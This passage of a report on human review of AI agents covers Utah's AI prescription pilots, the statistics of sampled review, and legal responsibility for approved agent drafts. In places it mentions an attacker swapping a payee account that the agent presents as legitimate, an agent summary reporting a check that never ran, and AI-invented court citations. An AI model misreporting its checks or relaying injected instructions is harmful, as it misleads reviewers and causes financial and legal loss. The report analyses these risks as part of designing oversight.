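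Disagreement with a person isn't necessarily an error, since a translator may have changed a passage that was already acceptable. The researchers searched 25,004 of the translation disagreements for recognizable patterns and could classify only 13.8%. In nearly all of those, the translator had smoothed awkward wording or moved phrases, and 145 involved terminology. Nobody knows how many of the rest mattered. The 1% for code could understate errors, since a rule can agree with a reviewer who missed a fault.

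The translation rule is still a poor one, because it checked a passage's length, structure and use of glossary terms but not whether the passage read well. Length is also a bad guide to risk in email, where a reply as short as "Yes, we accept the contract" could cost the owner more than any other in the queue.

Bindschaedler and colleagues would require every rule to specify which actions it covers, what its checks test, what they can't detect, and how to reverse a mistake. They would let documentation changes through only if the files are on an approved list, and never if the change affects logins, encryption, dependencies or important deployment scripts. A firm should also exclude files that contain instructions for its agents, which can look like ordinary documentation. The researchers argue that past agreement doesn't justify a rule by itself, because the next case may contain a fault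 that the checks weren't designed to find.

### A staged release in Utah

Utah is testing a gradual way to remove approval. In October 2026, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the state approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for acne. Physicians review the prescriptions in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
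2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews only a sample.

Only the first stage uses staged actions. Accounts of the later checks differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. In a post quoted in ABC News's *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the company promises a review at least weekly in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third. In the third stage, a physician will also review every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates.

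The pilot can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions, no patient suffers a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

These conditions are sensible, but the samples are too small to establish that the AI is safe. If physicians would agree with only 90% of its prescriptions in the long run, a batch of 100 would still reach 95% agreement about 6% of the time. 100 patients without a serious adverse event are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

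The limits on what the AI can prescribe probably protect patients more. It can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the pilot excludes severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also requires all parties to agree in writing before the company can extend the pilot to other services.

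Reviewing a sample afterwards measures how well the AI is doing but does little to protect patients outside the sample. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A 10% sample would catch one of them on average, and would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Sampling may be acceptable for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using, but it would be a weak safeguard for a drug that could do lasting harm in a week.

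### The argument over dropping approval

A related pilot in Utah has caused more controversy. Since January 2026, an AI from the startup Doctronic has handled prescription renewals for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew prescriptions in that class by itself. Physicians then check a random sample of about 10% of renewals.

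In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good answer about the first stage, but the board members were worried about side effects and drug interactions if renewals later became automatic, according to the Associated Press story *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, published by ABC News (2026). In July, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but the company expected to end that review soon.

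One argument for relaxing review is that delay causes harm. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* (2026) reports that late prescription renewals are an important reason patients interrupt long-term treatment, which can put them in the hospital. For these patients, *c* includes days without medicine as well as a physician's time. Margaret Busse, who runs Utah's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that AI could lower costs and improve access in low-risk care.

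The critics' best argument is that a routine request can come from a patient whose condition has changed. ICT&health cites legal and medical experts who regard even a renewal as a clinical decision that may require recent laboratory results. The AI is supposed to send such cases to a physician. In the early results, it referred 28% of cases, and physicians considered 69% of those referrals appropriate. The 69% figure doesn't measure how many cases the AI should have referred but didn't.

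Physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal decisions, and with 97% after a second physician had reviewed them, so some of the original disagreements seem to have come from the first physician's judgment. The Utah Department of Commerce's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that none of the reported disagreements carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. It also lists possible weaknesses found by outside testers who deliberately tried to mislead the system, and agreement on ordinary cases can't reveal those.

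Dropping approval seems easier to justify for acne creams than for 192 drugs that people take for serious conditions. The wrong cream does little harm, and the harm is usually visible, but a patient may not notice that a blood-pressure drug has become unsuitable.

### Conditions for relaxing review

The owner of the software firm could adapt Utah's approach. The owner would first need to limit the possible loss in a way that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. For standard acknowledgments, the owner could fix the wording and let the agent fill in only the customer's name and order number. The software would reject any other text, so an attacker's instructions could do little.

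The owner should also keep a separate record for each kind of action, as Doctronic must for each class of drug, because two hundred good replies are no evidence that the agent handles payments well. The owner should restart the count when the agent's underlying model changes, since the old record may not apply to the new model. Careless review makes any of these records less reliable.

Once the owner stops approving each action, they need to check a large enough sample to notice if the agent's work gets worse. Suppose the agent sends 150 replies a week, the owner reads 10% of them afterwards, and the share of bad replies rises to 5%. If the owner catches half of the bad replies they read, their chance of noticing at least one that week is only 32%. A small firm would therefore need to read more than 10% of replies, at least in the first months.

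The owner should decide in advance what will make approval required again, such as one serious complaint or two bad replies in a month. The agent must not be able to change that setting. It also helps to record when each permission changed, so the owner can check whether complaints rose after a review was relaxed. Utah expects companies in its pilots to publish the dates they move between stages, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

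### When undo or a delay works better

Undo is often cheaper than staging if someone is likely to notice a mistake soon. Suppose 5% of the agent's edits to the firm's help pages are wrong. A wrong page costs $50 in extra customer support if it stays up, but only $5 if someone spots it early and restores the old version. If *q* is the chance of spotting it early, letting the edits run costs an average of

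0.05 × ($5*q* + $50(1 − *q*))

With an 80% chance of spotting a bad edit early, undo costs 70 cents per edit. Staging costs $1.75 per edit, made up of 50 cents for the review and $1.25 for the half of the bad edits that the owner misses. Undo is cheaper as long as the chance of spotting a bad edit early is more than one in three. The calculation doesn't apply to a leak, because anyone who read a password on the page still knows it after the old version is restored.

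When failing to act would do more harm than acting wrongly, a delay that gives people time to object is better than staging. If the agent stages the renewal of the firm's web address and the owner is ill that week, the website may go offline. The price is small and known in advance, so the agent could announce the renewal a week ahead and complete it unless someone objects. It could do the same for a tax payment of a known amount, where missing the deadline is certain to bring a penalty.

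For other actions, a delay helps only if something useful can happen during it. Ten minutes may be enough for an automated check to run or for an owner at the desk to reconsider. If no check runs and the owner is asleep, the delay only makes an email arrive later. For large payments, the delay after approval that Crowell & Moring recommended would also give a colleague time to stop a mistake that the approver missed.

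| Action | Suggested arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filing emails in folders | Run, with undo | Mistakes are cheap to reverse |
| Standard acknowledgment | Run, then check a sample | The owner has already fixed the wording |
| Correction to a help page | Run, with undo | Someone will probably notice a mistake |
| Renewal of the firm's web address | Announce, then run after a delay | Silence would take the website offline |
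| Reply to an individual question | Stage | The reply may make a promise or reveal a confidence |
| Payment to a new account | Stage, with a further delay if it is large | The firm may never recover the money |

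## Who is responsible when a person commits an agent's draft?

Staging leaves the last decision to a person, but that doesn't necessarily make the person responsible for everything that follows. Suppose the owner of the software firm asks for four laptops, the agent drafts an order for 40, and the owner approves it at 8 a.m. along with everything else in the queue. This raises separate questions about whether the order legally binds the firm, who pays for any loss, whether anyone could face professional discipline, and who deserves the blame.

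Financial liability, blame and professional discipline don't always coincide. A firm may have to pay for an order even when nobody could fairly blame the owner for approving it, and a lawyer can face discipline for a mistake that cost the client nothing.

### Who has to honor the order

The main US law on this is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for any program that acts without a person reviewing what it does, so the term covers much more than today's AI agents.

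Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed it. Under the same provision, which Massachusetts enacted as *Section 14*, a person can also form a contract with a program. The first rule applies if the agent buys laptops under a standing permission. The second applies if the owner reviews and commits the order, because the owner is then a person dealing with the shop's program.

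The order for 40 laptops would probably bind the firm whether or not the owner approved it. The law's drafters regarded a computer that orders goods as its user's tool, so the firm can't disown the order on the grounds that software wrote it. The owner's approval mainly gives the shop better evidence. Ordinary contract law still applies, so the firm might get out of the order if the shop had reason to know that 40 was a mistake.

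Section 10 of UETA sometimes lets people cancel an order they made by mistake. Suppose a customer buying from the firm's automated sales program types 1,000 licenses instead of 100. The customer can cancel if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the error promptly, return or destroy whatever the firm supplied, and not have benefited from it. A seller can't remove this right by contract, but it can avoid such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen.

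This rule is unlikely to help the owner with the laptops. It covers people's own errors, and here the agent chose the wrong number. The owner could argue that approving the order was a human error, but the approval screen gave them a chance to correct it. This is open to some dispute, because the law depends on whether the shop's program gave the buyer that chance, and the screen may belong to the buyer's own agent.

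Section 10 also covers orders that change on the way. Suppose the owner approves four laptops and the shop receives an order for 40. If the firm and the shop had agreed to compare fingerprints of each order to detect changes, and the shop skipped a comparison that would have revealed this one, the firm can refuse the altered order.

### Payments approved on a misleading screen

Legal responsibility for a payment often depends on whether the customer authorized it. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the customer consented to it, and the bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. A record that the customer's phone was used to approve the payment doesn't necessarily prove consent. But a bank's contract with a business customer can exclude some of these protections, including the rule on proof.

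Suppose an attacker has replaced the printing company's account number with one ending in 8820. The agent describes this as the supplier's new account, and the bank's screen shows the same number. If the owner approves, the payment is probably authorized, because the owner agreed to that transfer, even though the reason given for it was false. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), where fraudsters had persuaded a customer to send £700,000 abroad. It held that a bank generally has to follow a customer's clear instruction. Britain has since required banks to reimburse many victims of such fraud, including very small firms, but the payments still count as authorized.

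Now suppose the screen shows the account ending in 3391, but the software sends the money to the one ending in 8820. The owner has a much better argument because they never agreed to pay the second account. The bank might reply that its own authentication message showed the real payee. The dynamic linking rules described earlier matter here because they require the bank to show the payer the amount and the payee.

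US law is harder on businesses. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can usually charge a firm for a payment the firm didn't authorize. The firm can avoid this by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access through a source it controlled. That would be hard to prove if an attacker had worked through an agent that held the firm's login.

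### Why a signature carries a duty to check

The best-documented examples of professional responsibility for AI drafts involve lawyers. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (reproduced by Counsel Stack), a lawyer who presents a paper to a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have support and its legal arguments are at least tenable, among other things.

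In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the signer can't leave this inquiry to a partner or a trusted subordinate because the signature represents that the lawyer "personally has applied his own judgment." The Court held that a court couldn't also punish the signer's firm, but a 1993 amendment to the rule now normally makes the firm share responsibility.

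The duty makes sense because the court and the other side can't see how a filing was prepared. The signature gives them a named person who vouches for it and has something to lose. If the lawyer could leave the checking to a program, the signature would show only who submitted the filing. But lawyers often sign without considering what signing means, as Richmond (2025) points out in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*.

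A person who receives a draft too late to check it can still be held responsible for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a brief cited legal authorities an AI had invented. The local lawyer told the court that the filing had arrived at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had violated the rules of professional conduct, and issued $3,000 sanctions against only the other two. The lack of time seems to have helped the local lawyer avoid a sanction, but not the finding of a violation.

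In September 2026, New Mexico's Supreme Court held defense lawyer Stephen Aarons in contempt for failing to verify a brief he had prepared with ChatGPT for a murder appeal. It fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. According to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and expected "a bulletproof summary." The brief contained police testimony and witnesses that didn't exist. Aarons said he hadn't understood how much AI could invent.

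Professional discipline is separate from a court's sanction and can take away a lawyer's right to practice. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and made a referral to the state bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in the lawyer's filings. In Ontario, a lawyer who had used invented citations had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

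Sanctions against a lawyer can also hurt a client who never saw the draft. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case in which the judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI produced invented material. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so the total is not a count of punished lawyers.

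New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By the time of the article, Charlotin had logged 117 in the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter, although later additions could raise that number. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, so it is weak evidence that lawyers are checking more carefully. They may just be receiving fewer false citations.

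Better tools haven't removed the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products that look up real documents. It also describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules, under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist. Naming a specific check makes the rule harder to satisfy with a vague assurance.

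The owner of the software firm holds no professional license and so faces no discipline of this kind, but an accountant or physician who sends an agent's draft might face it under their profession's rules.

### Who pays for harm

Suppose the owner merges one of the agent's pull requests, and the new code deletes a customer's records. In California, the customer could sue the firm for negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* explains that state law already holds people and firms responsible for harm they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

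California's AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. This applies both to the company that sells the agent and to the firm that uses it. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* lists the law's effective date as January 1, 2026.

The law doesn't make the firm or the vendor automatically liable. Defendants can no longer blame the AI, but the version in GovBuddy's *AB 316* still lets them argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The firm could argue that no reasonable reviewer would have noticed the bad code, and the vendor could argue that the firm should have noticed it. The owner's approval could help the vendor, because a person had a chance to stop the harm.

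Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly includes software, even when the vendor supplies it as an online service.

Many losses from staged actions fall outside the directive. Only people, not companies, can claim, and a purely financial loss doesn't count. A firm that sends $4,500 to the wrong account therefore can't use the directive to recover the money. But a person could claim if a defective agent destroyed their family photos, because the directive covers the loss of data that people don't use for work.

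In that case, it would matter who approved the deletion. If the owner of the photos approved it carelessly, a court could reduce the compensation. If a repair technician approved it, the technician's mistake wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the owner, although the manufacturer might recover some of the money from the technician. The directive's introduction also treats a lapse in concentration as foreseeable behavior. A vendor that relies on people to read hundreds of similar prompts could therefore struggle to argue that their inattention was unforeseeable.

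### What the EU AI Act expects of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

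These rules would not cover most of the forty items in the owner's queue, but they would probably cover an agent that ranked job applicants and drafted the rejections, because the Act classifies AI for selecting job candidates as high-risk. The rules don't apply yet, because a July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

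Making reviewers aware of over-reliance is probably not enough. In Li, Dai and colleagues' experiment, a general warning worked much less well than an alert that interrupted people. The requirement that overseers have real authority may help more, since a reviewer who can't refuse a draft gains little from knowing about bias. Article 14 doesn't determine who pays when a reviewer makes a mistake, so national liability law has to settle that.

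### The moral crumple zone

Even when the law makes the firm pay, people may blame the employee who clicked "approve." The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where this blame is unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

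One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. A reviewer who approves a payment because the agent's summary reports a successful check is in a similar position if the check never ran.

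The obvious reply is that a reviewer, unlike the operators, has time to refuse. The owner can open the invoice or call the supplier before releasing a payment. Someone with that power should answer for how they use it. Otherwise a reviewer could approve drafts without checking them and face no consequences, and the approval step would falsely reassure everyone else.

I find the reply convincing only when the power to refuse is real.

 

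In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to approve, and real authority, which is effective control and depends on information and initiative. An employee who has to clear 400 drafts before noon has formal authority but little real authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats it as crucial to establish how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue.

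If the order screen clearly showed "40 laptops" beside the total price, the owner deserves much of the blame for approving the order. Approving the email to the auditor deserves less blame, because the invoice lines were hidden in its attachment. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw only a short description approved more than half of the violations. A mistake that most people would make is stronger evidence of a flaw in the screen than of a flaw in the person using it.

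Responsibility for approving a single draft is also separate from responsibility for how the review is set up. The owner chose the agent, decided which actions to stage and let the queue grow to forty items, so the owner may be at fault even if nobody could have spotted the error that morning. An employee who only works through the queue made none of those choices. Several people can be at fault for the same mistake, so blaming the firm or the vendor doesn't clear a careless reviewer.

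### Managers who blame an "AI employee"

Reviewers may also shift blame onto the agent. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) jokes that people will soon excuse a missed email by claiming their agent didn't flag it. But Siegler still turns down replies drafted by agents, partly to know what people are told in Siegler's name.

Wiles and colleagues, from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, tested whether calling an AI an "employee" weakens that sense of ownership. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their employer listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. About a week later, they invited the managers to take part in an experiment, and 813 gave usable responses.

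Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. Afterwards, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI.

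Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Differences appeared among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their charts:

| Outcome in that subgroup | With the "AI tool" label | Change with the "AI employee" label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (F1 score) | 0.44 | About 0.07 lower |
| Asked for another review when a needless request carried a penalty | 50% | About 22 percentage points higher |
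| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | About 8 percentage points higher |

These managers found errors less accurately and were more willing to pass the work to someone else. The researchers call the result an accountability wedge, because people feel the AI is responsible although nobody can discipline or penalize it.

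The subgroup was small. If it made up the same 23% of those who finished, it had about 187 people, or roughly 60 per label. The researchers also didn't assign managers to organizations, so something else about firms with AI on their charts could explain why the label mattered there. The documents were a test, so nobody's job depended on them.

Some popular accounts omit these limits. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) present the drop in error detection and the shift in blame as general effects. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* correctly explains that the differences were not significant overall and appeared in the subgroup.

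In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles recommends naming a person who owns each agent and answers for its mistakes. That would make it harder to blame the software. But if the named person can't change the agent's settings, limit its queue or switch it off, they become a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

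### Records of what the reviewer could have known

To judge a reviewer fairly, an investigator has to distinguish what the screen showed, what the reviewer could have looked up and what only someone else could have known. An approval record like the guarded commit's identifies the version and the evidence on file, but the investigator would need more information to make those distinctions.

| Record | What it helps establish |
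|---|---|
| An exact copy of the approval screen, including any warnings | What the reviewer could see without further effort |
| The evidence within reach, and which items the reviewer opened | Whether a useful check was possible, and whether the reviewer attempted it |
| When the item arrived, when the reviewer opened it and decided, and how many others were waiting | Whether the reviewer had enough time |
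| The reviewer's instructions and permissions, and what happened after earlier refusals | Whether refusing was a real option |
| The agent's logged actions and the origins of its data | Whether anyone could have traced the fault before the approval |
| Earlier complaints and known faults | What the firm or the vendor knew and the reviewer may not have known |

These records can be misleading too. A reviewer whose screen stayed open for ten minutes may have read carefully or may have left the desk. Copies of approval screens can also contain customers' private information, so a firm should limit who can see them and how long it keeps them.

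The vendor may hold some of the most important records, such as the agent's logs. Under the EU's new directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once an injured person presents a plausible claim, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A firm suing over a lost payment can't rely on that rule, so it would be wise to keep its own copies. For the laptop order, a saved copy of the screen might settle most of the argument. If it shows "40 laptops" next to the price, the owner had a fair chance to notice, but if it shows only "laptops, as requested", much of the fault lies with whoever designed the screen.
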